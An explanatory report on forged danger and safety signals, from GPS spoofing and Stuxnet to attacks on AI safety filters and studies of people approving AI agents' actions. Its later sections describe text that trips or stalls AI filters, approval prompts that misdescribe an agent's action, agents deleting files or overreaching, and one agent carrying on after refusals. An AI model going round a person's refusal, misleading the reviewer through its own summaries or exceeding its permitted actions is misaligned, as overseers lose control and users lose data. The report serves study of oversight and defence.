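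Voluntary reports are a poor substitute for automatic records. *GNSS Vulnerabilities and Emerging Threats* (Berz, 2026) compares pilots' reports with interference that equipment detected. Berz, head of navigation at EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, presented it at a workshop of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. Between December 2025 and May 2026, pilots reported between 2.6% and 8.1% of detected events each month. From December to March, their reports rose from 41 to 94 while detected events fell by a quarter, so the reports alone would have suggested that interference was getting worse.

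Crews can also report less as false warnings become routine. One crew comment in the OPSGROUP report reads, "We see this all the time now, so we stop reporting". Finland's transport agency received 1,704 reports of GPS interference in 2025 and 421 in the first two months of 2026, according to Hunt. The faster pace could be due to more interference, more willingness to report it, or both.

### Obeying, ignoring and switching off

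Crews have responded to false terrain warnings in all three ways. A manager at a European airline told AFP that crews quickly recognise the first warning as false, but the airline still asks them to carry out the emergency climb and then analyse what happened. If they find no danger and the warning returns, they turn the alarm off. Most of the pilots in the simulator also obeyed the first terrain warning and stopped obeying when it came back.

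Obeying a doubtful terrain warning is usually the safer choice near the ground, but not at cruising height, where there is no terrain to hit and the climb itself is dangerous. An airliner at that height has little speed to spare, and OPSGROUP describes crews whose speed fell rapidly into the red band on the display, which marks the approach to a stall. According to Berz, the most severe threat from satellite-navigation interference is sudden climbs that crews have not coordinated with controllers.

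One air traffic control centre gave OPSGROUP the closest thing to a record of how crews responded to terrain warnings. Between January and July 2024, its controllers filed 2,021 reports of GPS interference and classed 595 of them as spoofing. The reports included 36 terrain warnings and eight climbs that the crew had not coordinated with the controller. If terrain warnings caused all eight climbs, crews climbed in response to about 22% of the reported warnings. The true share is probably lower, since controllers notice a climb but may never hear about a warning that the crew ignored.

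Some crews now react late to warnings. OPSGROUP says false warnings are so common that crews have become used to treating them with suspicion, and it warns of a "normalization of risk", in which small departures from the rules gradually become the norm. Ron Hay, president of the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations, told CNN that he fears the same thing, though he has not experienced spoofing himself. This is the cry-wolf effect, but unlike in the experiments, a pilot at 36,000 feet can often tell that a terrain warning is false without considering how often the alarm has been wrong before. Learning to dismiss warnings at that height therefore does not necessarily lead to dismissing them near the ground.

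Crews hear false warnings both in cruise and on approach. In the Thai Airways data, 82% of the interference events occurred in cruise and about 14% during descent, approach or landing, and false data left in an aircraft's memory can add warnings on approach. A crew descending through cloud towards hilly country cannot easily dismiss a warning, but they may hesitate to act on it if they have heard many false ones in cruise. Researchers have no good measure of how often this happens.

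Other crews sometimes silence the alarm with a switch that inhibits terrain warnings, an airline pilot told CNN. OPSGROUP found that a sizeable number of crews and operators were also resetting equipment using its circuit breakers, in some cases without official approval. Operators who reset the terrain computer this way reported no further false warnings during the flight, but OPSGROUP calls that evidence anecdotal.

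OPSGROUP also surveyed 1,997 people, nearly all of them pilots. About 70% rated their concern about the effect of spoofing on flight safety as very high or extreme, and 91% as moderate or higher. Three-quarters had experienced spoofing, but people who had experienced it or were worried about it had more reason to respond. The ratings are also weak evidence of what crews do, because a worried pilot might obey every warning or might be quick to switch the alarm off. The survey also asked whether spoofing had put respondents in unsafe situations, but OPSGROUP did not publish the answers.

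### What crews should do, according to the industry

OPSGROUP advises crews to decide before the flight how they will respond to each kind of warning. They may inhibit enhanced warnings at cruising altitude if their company allows it, but should always act on a basic warning at once, because spoofing cannot cause one. This advice is sound if the crew can tell the two kinds apart within a second or two, while the spoken "pull up" warning is sounding.

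An inhibited alarm is also easy to forget. OPSGROUP suggests that crews set a reminder to restore their settings at a chosen place on the route rather than at a set time, because spoofing can change the aircraft's clock.

The workgroup also wanted to replace the pilots' trained reflex with a short pause, perhaps five seconds, to check the height, the weather and the phase of flight. A pause would prevent most needless climbs in cruise. But at 200 knots an aircraft covers about 1,700 feet in five seconds, which could matter a great deal if the warning is real. OPSGROUP reports no trial of the pause. The workgroup also asked for a clear procedure for warnings that repeat on approach, because a crew that goes around and repeats the approach is likely to get the same false warning.

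Manufacturers' instructions are stricter in some cases. OPSGROUP complains that the instructions do not cover every situation and that following them strictly in cruise adds to the danger of a stall. Manufacturers and authorities have traditionally opposed resetting circuit breakers in flight, partly because a pilot may have to leave the seat and could pull the wrong breaker.

The regulators' advice quoted in 2026 was more general. Writing for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), Franklin (2026) tells crews in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* to compare several sources of navigation, keep to procedures and report what they see, but does not say whether to obey a terrain warning. He adds that crews may not know at first whether they have a technical fault or a problem that affects the whole airspace. According to Hunt, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator,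 warns in a guide that crews who lose trust in these systems may find it hard to regain that trust and may respond differently to alerts.

Thai Airways asks crews to note in the aircraft's technical log that it has flown through an area of interference, so the next crew can check for it. IATA wants air traffic control to have a separate alarm on the ground that compares each aircraft's altitude, measured by air pressure, with the minimum safe altitude for the area. The false signals would not affect that alarm, nor would a switch in the cockpit, but a controller would still have to pass the warning on in time.

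### Has anyone ignored a real warning?

Crews told OPSGROUP that they had missed important and valid warnings among the many that spoofing sets off. OPSGROUP does not describe any of these cases. It also fears that crews will take genuine terrain warnings less seriously, but this is a prediction. Two fatal accidents have involved interference with satellite navigation, but neither is known to have happened because a crew discounted a true warning.

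On 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines flight to Grozny, in Russia, lost GPS, and its pilots reported "pull up" warnings near the airport. Fog made it hard to land using radio beacons. After two failed attempts, the crew turned back towards Baku. The aircraft then lost its main flight controls and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing at least 38 of the 67 people on board. In October 2025, President Vladimir Putin said that Russian air-defence missiles had exploded near the aircraft. Damage from the missiles accounts for the loss of control. Figuet told CNN that interference did not cause the crash but had stopped the crew from landing where they should have.

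The second accident involved jamming. On 14 May 2026, a medical flight hit a mountain near Ruidoso, New Mexico, before dawn, killing all four people on board, according to WTOP News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane’s GPS system before it crashed* (2026). The American military was jamming GPS in the area, and the authorities had warned pilots in advance. When the crew had trouble, a controller got the military to stop. The pilots then said they could see the airport and would land visually, and the controller allowed the jamming to resume shortly before the crash.

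Jamming can remove enhanced terrain warnings, so the New Mexico crew may have lacked an alarm they would normally have had. That would be a false all-clear rather than a real warning that the crew ignored. This is unconfirmed, and investigators do not expect to give a cause until 2027. Experts pointed out that losing GPS should not by itself bring an aircraft down.

The lack of a documented case is only mildly reassuring. If crews in the affected regions received one genuine terrain warning a month between them and wrongly dismissed one in fifty, a wrong dismissal would happen about once every four years, and it might not cause an accident that anyone would investigate. OPSGROUP wrote its warning after only a year of widespread spoofing.

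### False collision alerts near Washington

On 1 March 2025, at least a dozen flights near Washington received false alerts that other aircraft were on a collision course with them. Officials blamed tests of anti-drone equipment, and the Secret Service denied involvement.

Spoofing of the kind seen near war zones probably does not explain these alerts. According to OPSGROUP, it does not disturb the normal collision warnings for aircraft within 40 nautical miles. But if the officials were right about the tests, the two problems have a similar origin, because both times a measure against drones disrupted a warning system on other aircraft.

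A false collision alert near an airport is harder to dismiss than a terrain warning in cruise, because another aircraft could well be close by. The simulator pilots lost trust in such alerts only after several false ones, and an isolated burst gives crews little chance to learn that the alerts are false.

The dispute over the cause also makes it harder to prepare crews for the next incident. OPSGROUP thinks a crew's best protection is knowing where spoofing is happening, and online maps now track it daily. Those maps show interference with satellite navigation, so they would not have helped the crews near Washington, whose collision alerts did not depend on satellite navigation.

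## Case reports of outsiders faking danger or safety

Armies that disturb airliners' terrain alarms are usually trying to mislead drones and missiles. Other outsiders have tried to deceive an overseer or a machine, some by faking safety and others by faking danger.

### Normal readings at Natanz

Stuxnet is malicious software that a Belarusian security company found in 2010. It apparently targeted the plant at Natanz, Iran, where thousands of centrifuges (tubes that spin at very high speed) enrich uranium. According to *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), it was meant to make industrial controllers work as the attacker intended while hiding the changes from the equipment's operator.

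Ralph Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), a study of the code and the plant, describes two attacks that popular accounts merge into one, in which operators watched normal readings while the centrifuges broke apart. The earlier version would raise the pressure in the centrifuges while the control-room screens repeated 21 seconds of older readings, so operators would see a plant running normally and any software alarms would not go off. The later version, from 2009, changed the centrifuges' speed and did not replay old readings. It hardly needed to, because the speed is normally constant and a display that took its figures from the infected controller would have kept showing the last normal speed.

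The later version raised the centrifuges' speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes. About a month later, it slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again. Langner thinks experienced staff could have heard these changes by taking off their ear protection in the centrifuge hall. The attackers could not control the noise, but staff who trusted the displays had little reason to listen for it.

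The plant's frequent breakdowns also helped to hide the attack. Its centrifuges broke so often that Iran had built a system to isolate the broken ones while the rest kept running. A grey dot on a screen marked each isolated centrifuge, and grey dots appear in official press photographs from 2008. Staff could easily have mistaken a few more for routine failures. Langner believes the attackers avoided destroying hundreds of centrifuges at once because engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. He also believes they wanted the engineers to feel that they could not understand their control systems. He inferred this from the code, and the engineers have not confirmed it.

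Researchers know much more about Stuxnet's code than about what it did. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used inspection reports to show that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. That was more than a tenth of the plant's peak of 8,692 within months, while officials close to the inspectors put normal failures at up to 10% a year. Albright and his co-authors call Stuxnet a reasonable explanation, but they could not confirm that the plant used the motor controls the code looks for, or rule out badly made centrifuges as the cause.

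Iranian officials contradicted each other. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges", while the head of the atomic energy organisation said his staff had stopped the virus before it did harm.

The centrifuge losses also fit the dates of the later version of Stuxnet, but the replayed readings belong to the earlier version, whose effect is unknown. The best evidence of forged readings and the best evidence of damage therefore come from different attacks. Somebody built a false all-clear for a real plant, but the public record does not show that an operator saw a replayed reading while a centrifuge broke.

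### A false fault in a power company's laboratory

An experiment at the Israel Electric Corporation shows more clearly what an operator might do. *Stealthy Deception Attacks Against SCADA Systems* (Kleinmann, Amichay and colleagues, 2017) describes the experiment, which took place in the company's test laboratory. Operators use SCADA software to supervise equipment spread over a wide area. The experiment used real control-room software, 11 real controllers and a simulated power network based on measurements from a real circuit.

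False data made one of the two power lines on the operator's screen appear dead, with no voltage or current, although it was working normally. The operator followed the procedure for such a fault, which is to open and close switches so that the other line feeds the dead one. The operator gave the first command about 35 seconds after the false readings began. From then on, each switch did the opposite of what the operator ordered, while the screen showed the repair succeeding and, by the end, full power. The simulated customers were left without power.

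This attack combined a false alarm with a false all-clear, and the operator caused the blackout by responding correctly to what the screen showed. All the readings on the screen agreed, so only evidence from outside the control room could have raised doubt. When a line really fails, people soon call to complain, so the absence of calls would have been a small sign that the first fault was false.

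Kleinmann and colleagues report that their attacks "all successfully fooled the operator", but they do not say how many operators took part or what those operators knew beforehand. Three of the six authors worked for the company. The experiment shows that such a deception is possible, but does not show how often it would succeed. The researchers also assume an attacker who is already inside the network, knows the equipment well and has got past the ordinary network monitoring that would have detected the researchers' method.

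### Sirens without a storm

The City of Dallas's *Update on Dallas sirens* (2017) reports that all 156 of the city's emergency sirens went off at 11:42 p.m. on Friday 7 April 2017. The sirens normally warn of tornadoes and other dangerous weather. Staff tried various procedures to silence them and succeeded at 1:17 a.m. by shutting down the whole system.

*Hackers Set Off Emergency Sirens Across Dallas* (Morris, 2017) reports that residents made more than 4,400 calls to 911, about one for every 360 people in the city of 1.6 million. Many callers reportedly feared a violent attack. The sirens did not indicate the type of danger, so anyone who looked outside and saw no storm had to guess at another one. The reports do not include how many residents who did not call took shelter and how many went back to sleep.

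The harm continued after the sirens stopped. *Not so silent night* (Stengle, 2017) reports that the city hoped to have the sirens working again by Sunday. Until then, Dallas relied on local media, emergency calls and a federal radio alert system, according to The Express Tribune. The city also warned that the sirens might sound during the repairs and asked people not to call 911 about them. The request made sense after a night of overloaded phone lines, but it also gave residents a reason to assume the next siren was false.

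Officials soon concluded that an outsider was responsible, probably someone in the Dallas area. They withheld the details for security reasons, so the public record covers the city's response well but contains little about the intrusion itself. The emergency director called it "a very, very rare event" and cited experts who said that most such breaches set off one or two sirens. Within days, the city manager began looking for weaknesses in other critical systems, including the water supply (City of Dallas, *City Manager update on outdoor warning siren system*). The council agenda for 12 April included a contract to immediately improve the sirens' security (City of Dallas, 2017).

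In March 2019, somebody set off tornado sirens at night in DeSoto and Lancaster, two suburbs of Dallas. According to press reports, the two cities then took their sirens out of service, a day before severe storms were due. An outsider can therefore leave people without a real warning even if they only meant to make noise. False collision alerts similarly led eleven of the simulator pilots to silence their alerts.

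### The Soviet missile alarm of 1983

An overseer can also refuse to believe an alarm. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre when the early-warning satellites signalled that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov reported a false alarm to his superiors, and no missiles arrived. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected from high clouds looked like the flames of a launch to the satellites' sensors. Accounts of his reasoning rely largely on what he said years later.

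He said he disbelieved the warning because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and he doubted the new satellite system. He was right, but the first and third reasons would be weaker against a forger. Sunlight on clouds produced the number of missiles by accident, whereas a forger who knew what the officer expected could choose a convincing number. An outsider planning a real attack would also benefit from an officer's distrust of the warning system. The radar would still be useful in every case, provided the forger could not tamper with it too.

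Petrov could also wait for more evidence, and the residents of Dallas could look out of the window. But some machines have to act on a danger signal at once, before anyone can judge whether it is real.

### Trains that had to brake

An emergency radio signal called radio-stop triggers the emergency brakes on Polish trains when their locomotives receive it. In late August 2023, unauthorized people sent the signal in several parts of the country. After some trains had stopped, the Russian national anthem and part of a speech by President Vladimir Putin came over the railway's radio frequencies, according to Brussels Signal's *Polish rail traffic disrupted by rogue radio signal with Russian national anthem* (2023).

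The first night's signals in the north-west delayed more than 20 connections, as Notes from Poland reported in *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023). On 29 August, 25 passenger trains stopped in four regions, according to TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*. Radio Gdańsk reported that nearly 100 trains were stopped or delayed over the weekend. The railway operator said passengers were never in danger.

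The deception was easy to discover because there was nothing on the line and the anthem strongly hinted at a fake. But the anthem is poor evidence of who sent the signal, because anybody can play one. *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* reports that police arrested two men in the eastern city of Białystok, one of them a serving police officer. He counts as an outsider here because his job gave him no authority over the trains. The arrests do not show who was behind the signals in other regions.

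A specialist quoted in Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions* says the signal can only make trains brake, not change their route or derail them. He adds that the operator had recorded several hundred misuses a year for many years and treated them as hooliganism, and that the August cases did not exceed the usual number. The new elements may have been the anthem and the war in neighboring Ukraine, which receives much of its Western military aid through Poland.

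Poland had planned to move its railways by 2025 to digital radio that checks who is transmitting. It is unclear whether that work is finished. Trains that still obey the old signal are vulnerable to the same abuse.

### Taxis that would not move

In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco found that a traffic cone placed on the bonnet of a driverless taxi immobilised the car until somebody removed the cone. The group, Safe Street Rebel, objected to the spread of the cars, which belonged to Waymo and Cruise, and posted videos of them stopped in the road with their hazard lights on.

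A human driver would have got out and moved the cone, which the car could not do. Stopping is a reasonable default when an unexpected object is on the bonnet, since the object could be a person. The protesters' videos show the effect clearly, but not how many cars the protesters stopped or for how long. Anyone who saw the cone could tell what had happened, but a remote employee who sees only a stopped car and a blocked camera may need time to work it out.

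Cruise lost its California permit to carry passengers without a driver in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The company's owner later gave up the taxi business, but this did not solve the problem. Waymo has kept expanding, and it is unclear whether a cone would still stop one of its cars.

### Text that trips an AI's safety filter

Many AI services check each request with a safety filter and block any that look dangerous. Some models are also trained to refuse them. Most research on these safeguards looks at harmful requests that get through. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) instead studies an attack in which an outsider adds a short piece of text to a user's harmless requests so that the filter mistakes them for dangerous ones. The user sees only refusals, and may blame the service or their own wording.

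The researchers tested the idea on mathematics problems, programming tasks and general questions. Their text blocked over 97% of requests on Llama Guard 3, a freely available filter, when they could examine the filter's inner workings. It blocked less than 16% on GPT-4o, then a leading model from OpenAI, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the researchers had no access to GPT-4o's inner workings. When they tested Llama Guard 3 without such access, the text blocked between 51% and 87% of requests, depending on where it was placed, which is still several times the rate for GPT-4o.

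Zhang and his co-authors suggest that GPT-4o resisted because it reasons about a request, but did not test this. The third version of Llama Guard was easier to trip than the first, so newer filters had not become more resistant. Llama Guard's developers may have accepted more false alarms to miss fewer dangers.

Zhang and colleagues also tried two existing defences. Both reduced the false alarms but made the filter much less accurate in ordinary use. Even with no attacker present, it caught less than 30% of dangerous requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones. In signal detection terms, that is a d′ below about 0.8, lower than that of the weaker of the two warning aids that Wiczorek and Meyer built.

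The attacker must also be able to alter what the user sends, for example through a compromised program on the user's computer. An outsider with that much access could often do more harm in other ways, although a series of puzzling refusals may attract less attention than a crash.

AI agents are easier to reach because they read web pages and documents written by strangers. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes how text in this material can make an agent's safety filter use far more computation than usual before it reaches a decision. The attack can succeed even if the filter eventually blocks the text, because the aim is to keep the filter occupied. An outsider can also use a misleading approval prompt to deceive the person overseeing the agent.

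*A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) lists deliberately triggering safety filters among the known ways to deny people a service. By 2026 the tactic had appeared outside the laboratory. According to Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), at least one spyware developer had put text about nuclear and biological weapons into a program. The text doesn't affect how the spyware runs, but seems intended to make an AI scanner refuse to continue before it reaches the malicious part. The tactic works only on poorly designed scanning systems, and conventional malware detection still finds the program.

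There is some evidence that text can trigger false alarms in current models too. Dan Q's blog post *Exploiting Thoughtcrime in LLMs* (2026) stopped two of Anthropic's Claude models from summarising it. This was one person's informal test, so it does not show how often such text works. Frichette describes a phrase that Anthropic published so that developers could test how their software handles refusals. Anyone who could get the phrase into a model's input could force refusals until somebody cleared the conversation. Frichette does not regard this as a flaw in Claude itself, and his article now carries a note that it is kept for historical purposes.

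The spyware triggers a false alarm that makes the scanner stop. If the surrounding software treats "no result" as "nothing found", it lets the file through. Lukasz Olejnik, who has written about the same weakness, recommends recording such a stop as "assessment incomplete" and checking the material again by other means.

### A stop that anyone can trigger

Emergency stops are easy to trigger so that people can use them quickly. A track worker who sees a car stuck on a level crossing may not stop the train in time if they first have to look up a password. An alarm that any single sensor can set off follows the same principle.

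Whether an open stop is worth having despite abuse depends partly on how much harm a false stop does. Suppose that pranksters stop 400 trains a year and that each stop delays 200 passengers by 15 minutes, for a total of 20,000 passenger-hours. A railway might well accept that delay if the open stop prevented one fatal collision. But that estimate is for stops scattered through the year, as pranks usually are. A hostile government could instead stop trains across the country on the day an army needed to move.

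Stopping a system can also protect against some dangers while leaving people exposed to others. A train standing on a line with working signals is fairly safe. But a driverless taxi stopped in the street may block a fire engine, a city that has turned off its sirens can't sound them when a tornado comes, and a stopped malware scanner protects nothing.

Designers can limit the abuse by making false stop signals easier to recover from or riskier to send. The cone would matter less if a company could clear it within a minute. Arrests add to the sender's risk, although several hundred misuses a year on Poland's railways suggest that few of the senders expected to be caught. Requiring proof of identity would deter more of them but could delay an honest warning.

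Stricter safeguards in AI models tend to be easier to trigger. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) notes that most models refuse more harmless requests as their safety training gets stronger. Its proposed method raised such refusals only slightly in one model and left them level or slightly lower in the others, so the trade-off may not be inevitable. However, those tests used ordinary harmless requests, not ones altered to look dangerous.

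### Deceptions that nobody discovered

Most of these cases involve faked danger, but that is weak evidence that outsiders fake danger more often than safety. When an outsider successfully fakes safety, nobody notices anything to report, except perhaps broken equipment that engineers attribute to wear.

Suppose, for illustration, that investigators recognise 90% of forged alarms and 5% of forged all-clears. If there had been 20 of each, the public would know of 18 forged alarms and one forged all-clear. Even forged alarms may be undercounted, since many of the simulator pilots who got false collision alerts thought the equipment was faulty. Reports may also overstate what attackers did. An organisation may prefer to blame an intruder for its own mistake, and an analyst who knows that malware was present may blame it for centrifuges that would have broken anyway.

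Stuxnet's most deceptive part, the replay of normal readings, was in its earlier version. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, reports that this version was in circulation as early as November 2007. Somebody sent a copy to a public virus-checking service that year, but no security company understood what it was. Analysts identified it years later with the help of old code left inside the second, much less careful version. Langner writes that without that code, the earlier version might never have come to light.

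## Studies of people who approve the actions of AI agents

At Natanz, a speed display that took its figures from the infected controller would have shown operators only what the controller reported. A person who supervises an AI agent is often in a similar position, because the agent helps write the request that the person must approve or reject.

### How an agent asks for permission

A coding agent combines a language model with a program called a harness. The user types a task, such as fixing a bug. The model replies with a request to use a tool, perhaps to read a file or run a command. The harness carries out the request on the user's computer and returns the result to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the task is finished. Office agents work similarly, with tools for email, payments and documents.

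Before some of these steps, the harness shows an approval prompt, and it runs the step only if the user accepts. The prompt is a safety signal in two ways. Its appearance marks the step as possibly risky, and the user judges the risk from its text. When no prompt appears, the user will usually assume the agent is doing something routine.

The harness decides when to ask the user for approval, but the model chooses the command. The agent also writes the summary that the user reads, as Weng (2026) points out in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, so it writes part of the warning about its own command.

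Even an accurate prompt can leave out important information. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that prompts show commands rather than their effects on files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. The light at Three Mile Island had the same flaw, since it showed the command sent to the valve and not the valve's position.

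Researchers showed in 2025 and 2026 that outside content can make an approval prompt misdescribe the action the user is approving. Such a prompt is a forged signal, usually a false all-clear.

### 290 reports of damaged and leaked files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Of these reports, 158 described confirmed harm done by the agent, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to settle their categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its work.

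They count the user's review as a contributing cause in 105 reports, or 36%. In 80 of these, the agent's actions ran automatically, typically because the user had turned on a setting nicknamed "YOLO mode" ("you only live once") that allows every action without asking. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for the user to make a decision. A few reports fall into both groups.

These two groups describe different failures. Somebody who has turned prompts off has no signal to misread. Only the 31 reports concern prompts that told people too little, and in those cases the prompt was at least partly at fault. Zhong and colleagues attribute the automatic approvals to fatigue, since users can otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. That is plausible, but some users may have just wanted the work done faster.

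One user of Cursor, a coding tool, switched off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The simulator pilots who put their collision alerts on standby took a similar risk, although they did so because of false alarms, not because the alerts blocked legitimate work.

The collection can't show how often approval fails, because people write about incidents such as an agent wiping their disk but not about prompts they read and refused, and nobody knows how many sessions ended without trouble. Other causes also appear in more reports than the user's review does. The model was at fault in 168 reports and the harness in 218, with many reports counted under more than one heading. Instructions that outsiders hid in material the agent read played a part in only 21, so most of this evidence concerns faults rather than forgery.

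Among the reports of harm or demonstrated attacks where the user's awareness is known, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately. In about 8% of these reports the user never noticed, and these cases typically involved the silent theft of passwords or keys. As with Stuxnet, deceptions that leave no visible damage are likely to be missing from any such collection.

### What a 97% approval rate means

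Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of approval prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. Anthropic does not explain the difference, so the two figures are weak evidence of a trend.

A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but still suspects that many users approve by reflex. It notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which shows that they do push back on some requests. However, they may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous.

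A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the prompts, and by June 2026 nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt.

Approval fatigue, the loss of scrutiny that Turan modelled, is hard to observe. A user who approves a request in half a second may be fatigued, or may have seen the same command forty times and know that it is harmless. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher has to include some requests that should be refused.

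### Two experiments with requests that deserved refusal

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Accepting it would not run anything dangerous.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In Turan's model of a tiring reviewer, even an exhausted person catches 20% of dangerous actions, which is more than these testers caught even early in a session. In ordinary use, people refuse 3% of prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands about as often, their d′ would be about 0.8, lower than that of Wiczorek and Meyer's weaker warning aid.

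People at their own desks may do better than the testers, who were not protecting their own code. Bank customers in the experiment by Schechter and colleagues behaved more safely when their own accounts were at stake. Fatigue may not be the only cause of the decline over a session, because the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the quickest to click. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It published the figures while announcing that an automated checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands, would replace most prompts by default.

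Still, the result is hard to explain away entirely, because the command was undisguised and a tester only had to read it to see the danger.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action separately, while the others used an automated reviewer or permission rules they had set in advance. The first group approved about 40% of the seven excessive actions. This was a better result than in Anthropic's test, which had more prompts and in which 86% of testers accepted the dangerous command.

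The frequency of bad actions may explain why Yan's participants did better than Anthropic's testers, even though they knew less about software and had to catch subtler actions. Seven of the 18 prompts in Yan's study deserved refusal, whereas Anthropic's testers met one bad command in a long run of harmless ones. Signal detection theory and the experiments on crying wolf both suggest that people look harder when danger is common. Yan's participants had also just practised judging examples of each kind of action, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. Real use is closer to Anthropic's set-up, because danger is rare and prompts are many.

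In both experiments, the prompts described the actions truthfully. Yan's agent overreached without an outsider's influence, and Anthropic's testers saw the dangerous command itself. A deceptive prompt would presumably be harder to catch, but neither experiment measured how much harder.

### What developers say they do

In two studies from late 2026, researchers asked people who use coding agents at work how they handle permission prompts. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

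| Answer | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim requests | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges | 76.6% |
| Look more closely at unexpected requests | 63.6% |

In interviews, practitioners gave some of the reasons they reviewed requests less carefully. One said that reading each request defeated the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another had worried about permissions at first, but said "I stopped caring" because the requests were so alike. A third described dropping review almost entirely when a delivery was due in three hours. Some paid less attention because the agent was working in a sandbox, a closed-off area that limits the damage it can do, which is sensible if the sandbox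 works as intended.

These answers are self-reports from volunteers and probably make them look more careful than they are. About 70% of respondents said they pay close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that testers missed an obvious danger six times in seven. But the two groups are different people, and practitioners working on their own projects may be more careful than the testers.

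The interviews also suggest why refusing a prompt is not always enough. One practitioner refused several requests while debugging, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it had found a permitted way to do the job or had got around the refusal. Salerno and colleagues note that a refusal doesn't make clear whether the user wants to forbid one command or the whole approach.

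Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and compared how they check an agent's code with how they check its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. These developers may see the code as the product and the actions as a means to it. But an action such as reading a file of passwords can do harm without leaving a trace in the finished code.

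Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Knowing about the danger evidently does not guarantee caution, though the correlation may arise because people who give agents more freedom have more chances to see something go wrong. The measure is also broad, since a developer who skips close review only for requests to read ordinary project files would count among the 61%.

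Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and kept 203. They removed duplicates, suspiciously fast answers and several submissions from bots, and one rejected answer began with the words "A strong survey response would be:".

### The argument that agents push people out

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current designs should be expected to produce these failures. A user has to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so the user relies on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent summary. The user also practises the underlying work less and becomes worse at judging it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, observing that the more a machine does by itself, the less prepared its operator is for the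 rare moments when they must step in.

They then add a step specific to AI. Developers may use people's approvals as evidence of success when they train or evaluate an agent. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident, simplified requests even if nobody intended it, and those requests would make the next round of users even less likely to look closely.

Mitchell and colleagues disagree with the objection that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. They argue that clearer explanations and better logs won't solve the problem, because a tired person won't read those either.

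The argument by Mitchell and colleagues is stronger on attention than on lasting decline in skill. Anthropic's testers became less watchful within a single session, and the colonoscopy study found that doctors did worse without AI after their clinics had adopted it. But much of the other evidence the paper cites on fading skills comes from essay writing, chatbots and older kinds of automation. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop in training as a prediction.

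Some evidence also suggests that experienced users supervise differently rather than less. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), describes measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. Someone who watches the work and steps in may catch more than someone who clicks through every request. The measurements don't show whether the interruptions came in time to prevent harm, or whether users were only correcting the agent's approach to the task.

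Companies that sell agents have raised similar concerns about approval prompts. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, told an American government consultation that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability. People get used to confirming and stop checking what they approve. Microsoft argued that agents should ask a person to approve only uncertain or high-impact actions. Google DeepMind expects attackers to cause fatigue on purpose or to show reviewers harmless-looking summaries.

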